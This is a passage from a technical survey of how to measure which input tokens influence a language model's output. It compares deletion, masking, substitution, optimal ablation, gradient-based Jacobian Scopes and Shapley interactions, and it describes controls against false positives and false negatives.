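Li and Janson's main theoretical result is that no replacement chosen independently of the text, such as zeros, the average vector or a vector from a randomly chosen text, can do less harm on average than $a^*$. This is because the harm from a random replacement is an average over fixed replacements, and each of those does at least as much harm as $a^*$, the best fixed replacement. Since $a^*$ also contains no information about the individual text, they attribute any extra harm from the other methods to spoofing.

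The extra harm from the replacement itself was large in GPT-2 small on sentences where the model has to choose between two names. For the median attention head or feed-forward block, the optimal constant, meaning the fixed vector that does the least harm, did 11.1 percent as much harm as zeros, 33.0 percent as much as the average vector and 17.7 percent as much as a vector from a random text. If the same holds for input tokens, most of the effect of replacing a token with a zero vector could come from the zeros rather than from the loss of the token.

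Li and Janson tested input tokens only as part of another experiment. They took prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and replaced the embeddings of the subject's tokens with a learned constant. The average probability of the right answer in GPT-2 XL fell from 30.6 to 8.7 percent. An older method, which adds random noise to the embeddings, lowered it only to 12.3 percent, perhaps because noise leaves some trace of the subject. They trained the constant to help the model recover after they restored some of its internal vectors, so a different constant could have produced a smaller drop.

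To use optimal ablation, a researcher must also train the constant on a set of many prompts with different words in the token's position. If the set held only the prompt with "steep", the best constant would be the embedding of "steep" itself, and the effect would be zero. The result measures how much that position matters across the set. The constant can then be applied to a single sentence, but it is guaranteed to do the least harm only on average across the whole set.

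Researchers have only partly adopted optimal ablation. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate a model's internal mechanisms, included it as a baseline. Its evaluations mainly use vectors taken from the model's run on a different real input, and it cites earlier arguments that the model would actually produce such vectors. A learned constant may be a vector the model would not produce. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) used zeros and left optimal ablation for future work.

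Replacing with zeros and replacing with an average can give similar results. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), switching off five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on school mathematics problems by 40.6 percent with zeros and 36.3 percent with the average vector, a difference within the variation between samples. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), the selected heads still mattered when zeros replaced averages, but tests of whether those heads were enough on their own became more variable. Both studies edited attention heads, so they give only indirect evidence about input tokens.

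### The objection from unnatural inputs

Many of these edits produce inputs that the model would never receive in normal use. Critics argue that a change in output may then show only how the model reacts to strange text. Hooker and colleagues made a version of this argument in a 2019 paper, saying that nobody can tell whether performance drops because information is missing or because the input is unfamiliar. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reply that the cause is unambiguous for a particular trained model, because the experimenter replaced a token and that changed the prediction.

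They do think unnatural inputs are a problem, but for a different reason. People expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data. On inputs unlike anything in that data, the output depends partly on accidents such as the random numbers that training started from. Suppose a classifier learns the sentiment of single words, and a researcher scores each word by replacing it with a mask token, which marks a hidden word. Every score compares the classifier's output for the word with its output for the mask token alone, which nothing in the training data determined. They call such scores "socially misaligned", meaning that people take the scores to show something they don't.

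They also compared five ways of removing tokens from inputs to BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model. They removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens at random and took a smaller loss of accuracy to mean that the altered inputs were less strange to the model. Replacing tokens with the mask token and blocking attention to them worked best. On film reviews, replacing tokens with zero vectors was up to 10.45 points worse than using the mask token for BERT, and deleting them was up to 4.72 points worse than blocking attention for RoBERTa. Averaging over substitutes was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

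The loss of accuracy in that last result may come from spoofing rather than from strange inputs, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Kim and colleagues, who aimed to avoid such inputs. A fluent substitute can reverse the meaning of a review, especially when most of its words are missing, and the original grade is then no longer correct. The mask token also had an advantage because it appears constantly in the original training of BERT and RoBERTa. Most current language models are trained only to predict the next token, without mask tokens.

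Hase and colleagues recommend training the model on edited inputs. For each training example, they added a copy with most of its tokens removed and the same label. This lowered accuracy on normal inputs by an average of 0.7 points, raised accuracy on edited inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between the edits. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, removing words chosen by a random search lowered confidence by 56 points in ordinary models and by 32 in the retrained ones. Some of that gap must come from the retrained models having learned to handle missing words. The resulting explanations also apply to the retrained model instead of the original, so the method doesn't help someone studying a large model that a company has already trained.

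*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* follows up the objection for models that predict the next token. Its researchers edited film reviews and counted an edited text as unnatural if it was less probable, according to the model, than 99 percent of the originals. For a version of Gemma-2b tuned to follow instructions, the results varied with the method that chose which words to edit:

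| Edit | Share of edited texts that counted as unnatural |
|---|---|
| Unknown-word token | 97 to 100 percent |
| Mask token | 93 to 99 percent |
| Blocking attention | 63 to 81 percent |
| Deletion | 20 to 81 percent |
| Fluent substitutes written by another model | 1 to 11 percent |

For a version trained to classify these reviews, no edit exceeded 2.3 percent. An edit that is harmless for one model can therefore be very strange for another.

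The choice of edit also affected the conclusions. For the instruction-tuned model, *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* reports that rankings of attribution methods agreed closely across three sources of fluent substitutes, but poorly across the other edits. However, these experiments changed between 10 and 50 percent of the tokens. Deleting one word from a long prompt is a much smaller change, and a model trained on internet text has probably seen many sentences with a word missing.

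The objection therefore limits what a researcher can infer from a token effect. If deleting "steep" lowers the probability of "rive", the model's output does depend on that edit. To conclude that the model uses "steep" when the sentence is intact, the researcher also has to show that the broken sentence didn't cause the drop. It is good evidence if deletion, a fluent substitute and an average over substitutes all lower the probability, because these edits have different side effects. Control edits, which change a token that shouldn't matter, provide a further check.

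### Matching the edit to the question

Deletion is a reasonable way to start an ordinary sweep of a language model because it takes little compute and needs no access to the model's internals. A few fluent substitutions can then test whether the largest effects remain. The other edits suit narrower questions.

| Question | Edit | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|
| What would the model write if the user left this word out? | Deletion | Shifts later tokens and can damage grammar or change how the text splits into tokens |
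| What does the output lose without this embedding, if nothing moves? | Zero vector | Gives the model a vector it never saw in training |
| How does the model respond when it can tell that a word is missing? | Mask or unknown-word token, if the model learned its meaning in training | Can act as a strange new word in other models |
| What happens if no other position can read this token? | Blocking attention | Creates a gap that the model may never have met |
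| How well does the output withstand interference here? | Many random tokens | Produces mostly nonsense, with some accidental meanings |
| Why this output with "steep" rather than "closed"? | A plausible substitute | Adds the meaning of the new word |
| How much does this token add to what the rest of the prompt implies? | Average over substitutes | Gives predictable tokens low scores and depends on the weights |
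| How much does this position matter across many similar texts? | Optimal ablation | Uses a constant that may match no real token |

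## Running the sweep at a manageable cost

To find the influential tokens in a prompt, a researcher repeats an edit at many positions. Deleting each token of a 40-token prompt in turn takes 40 runs, which is trivial on most computers. Trying every token of a 30,000-token vocabulary at every position takes about 1.2 million runs, so the researcher usually needs a way to try fewer edits.

### Three procedures

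A leave-one-out sweep deletes each token in turn:

1. Run the model on the full prompt and record the chosen measure, such as the log-probability of "rive".
2. Delete the first token from the list of tokens, leave the others as they are, and run the model again.
3. Restore that token, delete the next one, and continue to the end of the prompt.
4. Subtract each score from the full prompt's score to get the token effects, and sort them by size, keeping their signs.

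The sweep should skip the final "La" in the invented prompt, which is part of the translation. Deleting it would change which word the model is predicting.

A vocabulary sweep keeps the length fixed and tries many tokens in one place:

1. Decide what counts as an unchanged output, for example the same most probable next token, or a token effect within 0.1 nats of zero.
2. Choose a position and replace its token with the first token in the vocabulary.
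3. Run the model and record the measure and the most probable next token.
4. Repeat for the rest of the vocabulary.
5. Put the substitutes that left the output unchanged into the equivalent set, and group the others by the output they produced.
6. Move to the next position.

Each position takes 29,999 runs, because one of the 30,000 tokens in the vocabulary is already there. Many current models have vocabularies of more than 100,000 tokens, so 40 positions take more than 4 million runs.

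Greedy pruning looks for a small set of tokens that is enough to keep the output:

1. Decide what it means for the output to survive, for example that "rive" remains the most probable next word.
2. Delete each remaining token in turn, as in a leave-one-out sweep.
3. Among the deletions that the output survives, make permanent the one that lowers the target's log-probability least.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the shortened prompt, always comparing the output with the original one.
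5. Stop when every further deletion would change the output.

This takes at most 40 + 39 + … + 1 = 820 runs. A faster version goes through the prompt once and keeps all deletions that don't change the output, but its result depends more on the order of the tokens.

Pruning can reveal tokens that a leave-one-out sweep misses. In "The bank of the river was steep", deleting either "river" or "steep" can leave the output unchanged because the other word remains. Once pruning removes one of them, the other becomes essential. A tiny difference may decide which one is kept, so it isn't necessarily the more important word in the full sentence. The final set also may not be the smallest possible. Deleting one quotation mark might change the output when deleting the pair would not, and a procedure that deletes one token at a time would never try deleting both.

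### Saving time without approximating

Many edited prompts can easily be processed together when they all have the same length. In a decoder-only model, an edit at position 30 leaves the vectors at the first 29 positions unchanged, so the program can store them and recompute only the rest. This roughly halves the computation on average across all positions. An encoder-decoder model can't reuse its source vectors this way, because each one depends on the tokens both before and after it.

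Scoring a fixed output is faster than generating a new one. The model can score all 30 tokens of a known translation in one pass, but generating a new translation of that length takes 30 steps, one after another.

Trying fewer edits reduces the number of runs the most. A leave-one-out sweep followed by a vocabulary sweep at the three most influential positions takes about 90,000 runs instead of 1.2 million, but it misses positions where deleting the token changes the output little and substituting another changes it a lot. For example, deleting "The" from "The bank was steep" might not change the translation, but replacing it with "Barclays" would. Trying only substitutes that fit the sentence also reduces the number of runs. Kim and colleagues kept an average of 791 candidates in their averaging method, and at that rate 40 positions would take about 32,000 runs. The equivalent set would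 then include only plausible words.

### Closed models that return only text

Some commercial services return text without any probabilities. A researcher can delete words, regenerate the output and compare the texts, but this misses deletions that change the probabilities without changing the text. If the service allows random sampling, the researcher can send each prompt many times and count how often "rive" appears. With 100 samples, a true probability of 0.60 gives an estimate with a standard error of about 0.05. That is enough to detect a fall to 0.15, but a full sweep would take 4,100 requests. With about 800 samples of each prompt, a fall from 0.60 to 0.55 would equal only two standard errors.

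Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's regression over sentence variants also works with text alone. Alternatively, a researcher can run the sweep on an open model and test only the strongest candidates on the closed one. The two models may depend on different words, so a negative result from the open model is weak evidence about the closed one. The service may also add hidden instructions to the prompt or split the text into tokens in an unknown way, so the researcher can delete words but can't be sure of deleting exactly one token.

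### Jacobian Scopes

When the model's weights are available, a gradient can estimate the influence of every token at once. Liu and colleagues' Jacobian Scopes (January 2026, later revised) need one ordinary run and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how each number in a network affects a final score.

Let $x_t$ be the embedding of the token at position $t$. Let $y$ be the final hidden state, which is the vector at the last position after the last layer and its normalisation. The model multiplies $y$ by a matrix $W$, with one row for each vocabulary token, to get the logits. The Jacobian contains the rate at which each number in $y$ changes with each number in $x_t$:

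$$J_t = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t}$$

If the embedding changes by a small amount $\delta$, the final hidden state changes by approximately $J_t\,\delta$. Computing the whole matrix would take one backward pass for every number in $y$, often several thousand. Liu and colleagues instead choose one direction $v$ that represents the property of interest, and define the influence score as

$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert v^{\top} J_t \rVert_2$$

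A position's score is the furthest that $y$ could move along $v$ per unit of change in that position's embedding, if the change is small. A single backward pass from $v^{\top} y$ gives the scores for all positions.

The simplest choice of $v$ is the row of $W$ for a target token such as "rive". The score then measures how sensitive the target's logit is to each input token. Liu and colleagues call this score Semantic Scope. It has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a token makes "rive" more or less likely.

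The gradient of the KL divergence between the original and edited distributions can't measure a token's effect on all possible next words, because it is zero for every token at the unedited input. The divergence there is zero, its lowest possible value, and the gradient of a smooth function is zero at its lowest point.

The curvature at that point isn't zero, and it does differ between tokens. For a small change $\delta$ in the embedding,

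$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} J_t^{\top} F J_t\, \delta, \qquad F = W^{\top}\big(\operatorname{diag}(p) - p p^{\top}\big) W$$

where $p$ is the list of next-token probabilities. $F$ is called the Fisher information matrix. It describes how strongly the distribution responds when $y$ moves in each direction, and the computer can calculate it from $W$ and the probabilities it already has. Curvature normally requires second derivatives of the whole network. Here those derivatives are multiplied by the slope of the divergence, which is zero, so only $J_t$ and $F$ remain.

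Fisher Scope finds the direction $u_1$ in which a small movement of $y$ changes the distribution most. It uses $u_1$ as $v$, so it too needs only one backward pass. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, this direction accounted for about 37 percent of the total sensitivity in $F$, but using up to 256 directions improved the token rankings only slightly. Each extra direction also needs its own backward pass.

A third version, Temperature Scope, measures how much each token affects the model's confidence. It uses the direction of $y$ itself, because lengthening $y$ without changing its direction multiplies every logit by the same factor, which sharpens the distribution.

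Liu and colleagues timed one short translation prompt on a mid-range graphics card at 0.069 seconds for the ordinary run and 0.027 seconds for the backward pass. At that speed, a leave-one-out sweep of a 40-token prompt would take under three seconds even with the runs done one by one. A shortcut hardly matters there, but it becomes useful for prompts of thousands of tokens or large collections of prompts. The full vocabulary sweep would take about 23 hours.

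A gradient can also screen substitutes. If $g_t$ is the gradient of a logit difference with respect to the embedding at position $t$, replacing token $a$ with token $b$ should change the logit difference by roughly $g_t^{\top}(e_b - e_a)$, where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are their embeddings. Each substitute then takes one dot product instead of a run of the model. However, the estimate is only reliable for small changes to the embedding, and replacing one word with another is a large change.

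### Testing a ranking by removing tokens

A perturbation curve shows how the output changes as a researcher removes more of the tokens that a method ranks highest. If the ranking is good, the probability of the right output should fall quickly. Liu and colleagues summarised the curve with a score called the area over the perturbation curve.

They compared whole-distribution methods with single-target ones in a test of this kind, using six models: LLaMA-3.2 (1 and 3 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (1.5 and 3 billion) and Gemma-3 (1 and 4 billion). The English passages came from LAMBADA, a set of stories whose last word is hard to guess without the wider context. The translations came from IWSLT2017, which is based on TED talks, and the models predicted the last word of the English. In each of 1,000 passages per dataset, the researchers replaced the top 5, 10 and 20 percent of tokens with zero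 vectors and recorded the drop in the correct token's log-probability.

They compared their methods with random choice and two older gradient methods. Input × Gradient multiplies each embedding by the gradient of the target's logit. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient at 20 points on a path from an all-zero input to the real one, so it takes about 20 times as much computation as Semantic Scope. The table gives the scores for translation in the three larger models. A higher score means that removing the chosen tokens did more damage.

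| Method | LLaMA-3.2 3B, zeros | Qwen2.5 3B, zeros | Gemma-3 4B, zeros | Gemma-3 4B, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.61 | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.42 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 0.43 |
| Semantic Scope | 0.78 | 1.01 | 1.06 | 0.42 |
| Temperature Scope | 0.76 | 1.20 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Fisher Scope | 0.80 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 0.46 |

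The Scopes won in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The two exceptions were both in translation, where the result for Qwen2.5 1.5B was inconclusive and Integrated Gradients clearly won in Gemma-3 4B. Liu and colleagues suggest that the Gemma-3 result may be due to the model's attention, because most of its layers attend only to nearby tokens, but they didn't test this.

The Scopes often improved only slightly on the older methods. On translation in LLaMA-3.2 3B, Fisher Scope scored 0.80, the older Input × Gradient 0.77, and random choice 0.19. The comparison also slightly favours the Scopes, because it uses scores on the same passages to pick the best of three Scopes and the best of only two older methods. A researcher who has to choose one method in advance should expect a smaller advantage.

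Liu and colleagues repeated the test with padding tokens instead of zeros, and a Scope came first or tied for first in all 12 combinations. The loss on Gemma-3 4B became a narrow win (last column), so it had depended on the choice of replacement. On Gemma-3 1B, the padding test revealed little about the methods. In translation, all five gradient methods scored between 1.02 and 1.04 and replacing random tokens scored 0.85, so most of the damage probably came from the padding tokens themselves.

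### Confirming the candidates with real edits

These tests remove groups of tokens. In a 100-token passage, the smallest group contains five and the largest contains 20. Removing "river" and "steep" together, for example, could have a large effect even if removing either one alone has little. A method could also choose the right group but rank the tokens within it badly. So a good score on a perturbation curve doesn't show that the top-ranked token has the largest effect of any single token, or even much effect at all.

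Gradients are also limited because they describe only the effect of tiny changes to an embedding, and deleting a word is a much larger change. A token's gradient can be close to zero at the unedited input even when deleting the token would greatly change the output.

In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) compared gradient rankings with a form of activation patching. They replaced tokens' internal contributions to the prediction with contributions from a reference run, and measured how far the correct word's log-probability fell. The gradient rankings correlated with these effects at 0.41 in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and 0.40 in Llama-3.1 70B, where a perfect ranking would have scored 1. The experiment didn't delete input tokens, but it suggests a researcher shouldn't treat a gradient ranking as a list of measured effects.

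A gradient is still useful for making a shortlist. For a 2,000-token prompt, a researcher might take the 50 tokens with the highest gradient scores and 50 others chosen at random, then delete each one in turn. This takes 100 edited runs instead of 2,000, and only the effects measured in those runs should count as findings. The random tokens help show what the shortlist missed, but 50 is a small sample. Even if none of them had a noticeable effect, as many as 6 percent of the remaining tokens, or more than 100, could still have one (at 95 percent confidence).

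### Other ways to estimate the effects

Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution tries to improve on gradients by combining three quantities. For input token $i$ and the target at position $T$, the score is

$$\text{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

$M_i$ is the token's share of the information that attention carries to the target position, estimated from the attention weights and the size of the vectors they multiply. $S_i$ measures curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the embedding moves, and can be large even where the gradient is zero. $I_i$ is the KL divergence after masking the token. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both default to 0.5.

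The algorithm computes $I_i$ by masking each input token in turn, so it includes a complete leave-one-out sweep and takes at least as much compute as one. That sweep alone provides the single-token effects. Multiplying them by $M_i$ may hide a token whose removal matters if the attention estimate gives it a small share.

Pramanik and colleagues report that their method beats every alternative, but the size of its lead depends on the test. When they perturbed the input according to the attribution scores, using GPT-J and a dataset of long-range word associations, their method scored 10.3 and an earlier method, ReAgent, scored 1.68. When they deleted the top-ranked tokens instead, the scores were 0.60 and 0.57.

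The reported running times should also be treated with caution. The full method took 455 seconds for 1,000 examples of 512 tokens, and the same time for examples of 1,024 tokens. Two faster versions also took the same time at both lengths. Masking each token in the shorter examples would require 512,000 runs, or more than 1,100 a second, which seems far too fast for a model of GPT-J's size on a single graphics processor.

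An earlier method avoids both edits and gradients. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, split the logits into one part for each input token and a remainder $b$ from the model's fixed bias terms:

$$z = \sum_{k} z'_k + b$$

Oh and Schuler kept a separate vector for each token's contribution as it passed through the layers. Attention takes weighted sums, so it can process the contributions separately. The feed-forward blocks contain a curved function, which they replaced with its tangent line at the value the model computed. The parts then add up exactly to the original logits. To estimate a token's effect, they subtracted its part from the logits, applied the softmax, and measured the change in the next word's log-probability.

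The decomposition is exact as a sum, but it doesn't give the exact result of deleting the token. The attention weights, the scaling in each normalisation step and the slopes of those straight lines all keep their values from the full prompt. If a researcher deletes "steep", the attention heads that attended to it spread their weight over other words, and the subtraction doesn't account for this.

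The method saves less computation than its single forward pass suggests. For a 40-token prompt, that pass has to carry 820 separate contributions through each layer instead of 40 vectors. This is about as much work as replacing each token in turn while reusing the vectors for the tokens before it.

Oh and Schuler used the method on OPT, a model with about 125 million parameters, and found that its predictions depended most on words that often occur together, followed by grammatical links and repeated references to the same thing. They also noted that the gradient of log-probability approaches zero as the predicted probability approaches one. Someone comparing several texts could therefore wrongly conclude that context hardly matters for the model's highest-probability predictions.

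Researchers can train a model to predict effects instead of calculating them from a model's internals. Li and colleagues did this for hints in multiple-choice questions, in work first released in November 2025. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict how Qwen3-8B's answers would change without the hint. The Qwen3-8B copy was exactly right 83.4 percent of the time, compared with 58.1 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues take the gap as evidence that a model has an advantage in learning to explain itself. The untrained Qwen3-8B predicted a change in only 8.6 percent of cases, although the researchers had chosen questions so that the answer changed about half the time.

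The experiment always removed a whole hint from the end of a question, so it doesn't show that a model could predict the effect of deleting one ordinary word from a translation prompt. At the same accuracy, about seven of the 40 predictions in a sweep would be wrong. Each prediction also takes a model run, so predicting the effect would save little over making the deletion. Li and colleagues see such predictions as an addition to real experiments, and say that anyone using them for high-stakes purposes must check them with more rigorous methods.

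## Controls against false positives and false negatives

A leave-one-out sweep of a 40-token prompt gives 40 token effects, which a researcher can misread in two ways. In a false positive, a large effect comes from the disturbance that any edit would cause rather than from the loss of that particular token. In a false negative, the effect is near zero even though the output depends on the token, for instance because another token supplies the same information.

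### The same edit where it should not matter

Suppose that in the prompt "English: The bank was steep, Anna said. French: La", deleting "steep" lowers the log-probability of "rive" by 1.39 nats and deleting "Anna" lowers it by 0.30. The name has nothing to do with riverbanks, so its effect probably comes from breaking the sentence. The effect of "steep" is much larger, but one control word isn't enough to show how much such disturbances vary. An effect of 1.39 nats would stand out if 50 similar control deletions had effects between −0.4 and 0.5 nats, but not if five of them exceeded 1.39.

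The control words should resemble the tested word in length, frequency, part of speech and distance from the end of the prompt, so deleting a comma is a poor control for deleting an adjective. The controls should also come from the same kind of text. *XPROMPT* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) masked three random tokens in prompts for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. The original response kept 84 percent of its probability for a set of general instructions, but 94 percent for news articles and 96 percent for counselling conversations, where the prompts are longer. Controls from long prompts would therefore exaggerate effects in short prompts.

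False positives are hard to count because it can be hard to know which words shouldn't matter. In *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) solved this by adding irrelevant text to prompts. One prompt mentioned Japan, digressed in brackets about a bad dream, and then asked GPT-2 to name the capital. They kept only prompts where the model made the same prediction with and without the digression. They then compared seven methods for choosing a set of words that is enough to produce the prediction. The best method avoided the digression completely in 43 percent of cases, and none of the others did so in more than 13 percent.

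They used a similar control for translation, joining two unrelated German sentences and their English translations so that the words of one sentence should not affect the translation of the other. The search they recommend picked at least one word from the wrong German sentence in 9 percent of cases, compared with 42 percent for a method that multiplies gradients by embeddings. A researcher running a deletion sweep can use the same control. If deleting words from one sentence changes the translation of the other, the size of the change estimates how much deletion itself disturbs the model. This estimate may be too high for ordinary sentences because the joined text is unusual.

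### Random substitutes and same-length edits

In an earlier invented example, replacing "steep" with "closed" lowered the log-probability of "rive" by 3.40 nats. Random adjectives can show how much of that comes from losing "steep" rather than from the meaning of "closed". Suppose 50 of them, such as "purple" and "famous", lower it by 1.0 nats on average. Then only about 2.4 nats are specific to "closed". The researcher can also check the direction of the change. "Closed" should make "banque" more likely, while most random adjectives should have little effect on the balance between the two French words. (Activation patching needs a similar control for the donor, which supplies the replacement vector.)

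A deletion also needs a same-length replacement as a control, because deleting a token shifts the position of every later token. If deleting "steep" has a large effect but replacing it with neutral adjectives has almost none, the cause is probably the shift or the damaged grammar. Vafa and colleagues showed that position alone can distort a model's prediction. When they gave GPT-2 only the word "the" but encoded it with a later position, the most probable next word became "the" again. A one-place shift should usually have a far smaller effect, since GPT-2 dates from 2019 and this input is much stranger than a sentence with one word missing.

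### Repeated runs and balanced templates

Suppose a model draws its tokens at random, and "rive" appears in six of ten translations of the full prompt but only three of ten after an edit. The drop could be due to chance, because if the true probability is 0.60, the counts from two batches of ten unedited runs will differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. Running the unedited prompt in two batches shows this variation, and without this control a researcher may mistake chance for a token effect.

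If the model's probabilities are available, it is better to calculate scores from them and avoid sampling noise. For sampled outputs, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* ran each prompt 500 times, chose the most frequent response, and calculated scores from the probabilities of that fixed response. Chance could affect the choice of response, but not the scores for that response.

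Averages over many prompts can also mislead when one kind of word always appears in the same position. Suppose a researcher finds that adjectives such as "steep" have larger effects than nouns such as "river". If every prompt follows the pattern "The bank of the river was steep", the adjective always comes last, and its position may explain the difference. The researcher should add prompts such as "The steep bank was by the river", so that each kind of word appears equally often in each position. Experiments on repeated names balance the order of the names for the same reason.

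The answers need balancing too. In Li and colleagues' experiment on hints in multiple-choice questions, a hint named one of the four options at random. If the hints had always named the correct option, the model could have agreed with them just by knowing the answers.

### Choosing tokens on some prompts and measuring them on others

Large sweeps produce false positives simply because they test many edits. Suppose an edit counts as influential if its effect exceeds 2 nats, and 1 in 1,000 irrelevant edits passes this threshold. A sweep of 40 deletions will then produce a false positive about once in 25 sweeps, while a sweep of 100,000 substitutions will produce about 100. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a vocabulary sweep over a two-token source text involves about 60,000 edits and will produce about 60 false positives.

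If the sweep of 100,000 also finds 20 edits with real effects, the researcher has a list of 120, of which 100 are false positives. The researcher can filter out nearly all of these by testing all 120 edits on a fresh prompt with the same threshold. The expected number of false positives that pass again is about 0.1, while most of the real effects should pass. Testing each edit on 50 fresh prompts gives a good estimate of its average effect and adds only 6,000 edited runs to the original 100,000.

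A stricter threshold is less practical. To expect only 0.1 false finds among 100,000 edits, the researcher would need a threshold that only one in a million irrelevant edits passes, and finding that threshold would take millions of control edits. Even the rate of 1 in 1,000 is hard to establish. If one of 1,000 control edits passes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. The sweep could then contain between about 3 and 560 false finds.

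Measuring a token's effect on fresh prompts also corrects overestimates of its size. Suppose 1,000 tokens have no effect on average, but each token's effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats. If the variation is normally distributed, the largest effect in any one prompt will be about 1 nat. Reporting that number as the token's typical effect would be a false positive, because its average effect on other prompts will be close to zero. Real effects also shrink on fresh prompts, because a token is more likely to rank first in a prompt where its effect is unusually large.

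The fresh prompts need to vary in sentence pattern as well as in nouns and adjectives. If they all follow the pattern "English: The ___ was ___. French:", a quirk of that pattern can produce the same false positive every time.

The sweep will contain the 100 false finds even if the model always takes the most probable token. That removes sampling noise, so the model produces the same output each time, apart from rare differences caused by numerical error. Each false find is a real change in the output for one prompt, and the mistake is to treat it as a general fact about the token. When Jiang and colleagues deleted one "and", for example, the model's next word changed, but it doesn't follow that "and" would matter in other passages.

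### When two tokens share an effect

Redundancy is a common cause of false negatives. Chang and colleagues give the example "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". If you delete "doctor", the model can infer a doctor from "patient", and if you delete "patient", it can infer a patient from "doctor", so each word gets a low score. They say a leave-one-out sweep would rank "his" highest, even though the two nouns determine what the story is about.

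Suppose that tokens A and B together add 4 to the logit difference between "rive" and "banque". In a redundant pair, either token alone adds the full 4. In a joint pair, neither adds anything without the other. In an independent pair, each adds 2 regardless of the other. The first four rows of the table give the score for each combination of tokens, with the rest of the prompt unchanged.

| | Redundant pair | Joint pair | Independent pair |
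|---|---|---|---|
| Score with neither token | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score with only A | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Score with only B | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Score with both | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Leave-one-out effect of each token | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum of the two effects | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Shapley value of each token | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Interaction term | −4 | +4 | 0 |

Suppose deleting both tokens in a pair lowers the score from 4 to 0. If the tokens are redundant, deleting either one alone leaves the score at 4, so both leave-one-out effects are zero and the sweep misses the pair. If the score depends on having both tokens, deleting either one lowers it to 0, so the effects add up to 8, twice the pair's total effect. The leave-one-out effects add up to the pair's total effect only when the tokens are independent.

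The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, shares the total out exactly. It is a token's average contribution over every order in which the tokens could join the prompt. If $f(S)$ is the score when only the tokens in $S$ are present, and there are $d$ tokens in the set $N$, the value for token $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{1}{d\binom{d-1}{|S|}} \big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

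With two tokens, A joins either first or second. In the redundant pair, it adds 4 if it joins first and 0 if it joins second. In the joint pair, it adds 0 if it joins first and 4 if it joins second. The average is 2 in both cases, so the Shapley value detects the redundant pair but can't distinguish it from the joint pair, or from two tokens that each add 2 independently.

The interaction term does distinguish them:

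$$I_{AB} = f(\{A,B\}) - f(\{A\}) - f(\{B\}) + f(\emptyset)$$

For the redundant pair this is 4 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −4, and for the joint pair it is 4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +4. A negative value means the two tokens together add less than the sum of what each adds alone, and a positive value means they add more. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) shows how to split each token's Shapley value into what the token contributes alone and what the other tokens add to or take from that. In the redundant pair, each token's value of 2 splits into 4 alone and −2 from the other token. In the joint pair, it splits into 0 alone and +2 from the other token.

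Measuring the interaction between two tokens takes only one extra run, with both tokens deleted, because a leave-one-out sweep already includes the full prompt and both single deletions. Testing every pair is practical for a 40-token prompt, which has 780 pairs, but a 2,000-token prompt has about two million, so a researcher has to choose which to test. Repeated words and words with related meanings are good candidates.

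Testing pairs can still miss larger groups. If a passage mentions a river three times and any one is enough, deleting two mentions changes nothing, and the interaction for every pair is zero. The Shapley–Taylor interaction index, which Baniecki and colleagues use as a comparison, averages the pair's interaction over different subsets of the other tokens. With the same total of 4 units, it gives about −2.7 for each pair of mentions, because it includes the case where the third mention is missing. But the full average covers every subset of the other tokens, and a 40-token prompt has more than a trillion subsets.

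### Why pruning depends on order

Greedy pruning keeps only one member of a redundant pair, and the order of deletion can change both how many tokens remain and which ones. In "The steep, muddy bank of the river collapsed", for example, "rive" might stay the most probable next word as long as the prompt contains "river" or both "steep" and "muddy". A left-to-right pass would then delete "steep" and "muddy" and keep "river", while a right-to-left pass would delete "river" and keep both adjectives.

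Both results are valid, since each set is enough to keep the output, but neither shows that the deleted words had no influence. Running the pass in both directions takes little compute, and a difference between the results is a sign of redundancy.

Vafa and colleagues looked for the smallest set of tokens that is enough, which doesn't depend on any order. For an output token $y$ and the subset $x_S$ of the input tokens, they wanted

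$$\arg\min_{S} |S| \quad \text{such that} \quad \arg\max_{v} P(v \mid x_S) = y$$

The condition requires that $y$ remain the most probable next token when the model receives only $x_S$. For example, GPT-2 needed only "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the" to predict "constitutionality" in a sentence about a court ruling.

The two invented pairs also differ in the size of the smallest set of tokens that preserves the output. If the output needs all 4 units, one token is enough for the redundant pair, while the joint pair needs both. Changing the output requires deleting both tokens of the redundant pair but only one of the joint pair. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky searched for such minimal deletions in 2016. Running both searches shows whether separate tokens can each preserve the output or whether it depends on tokens that only work together.

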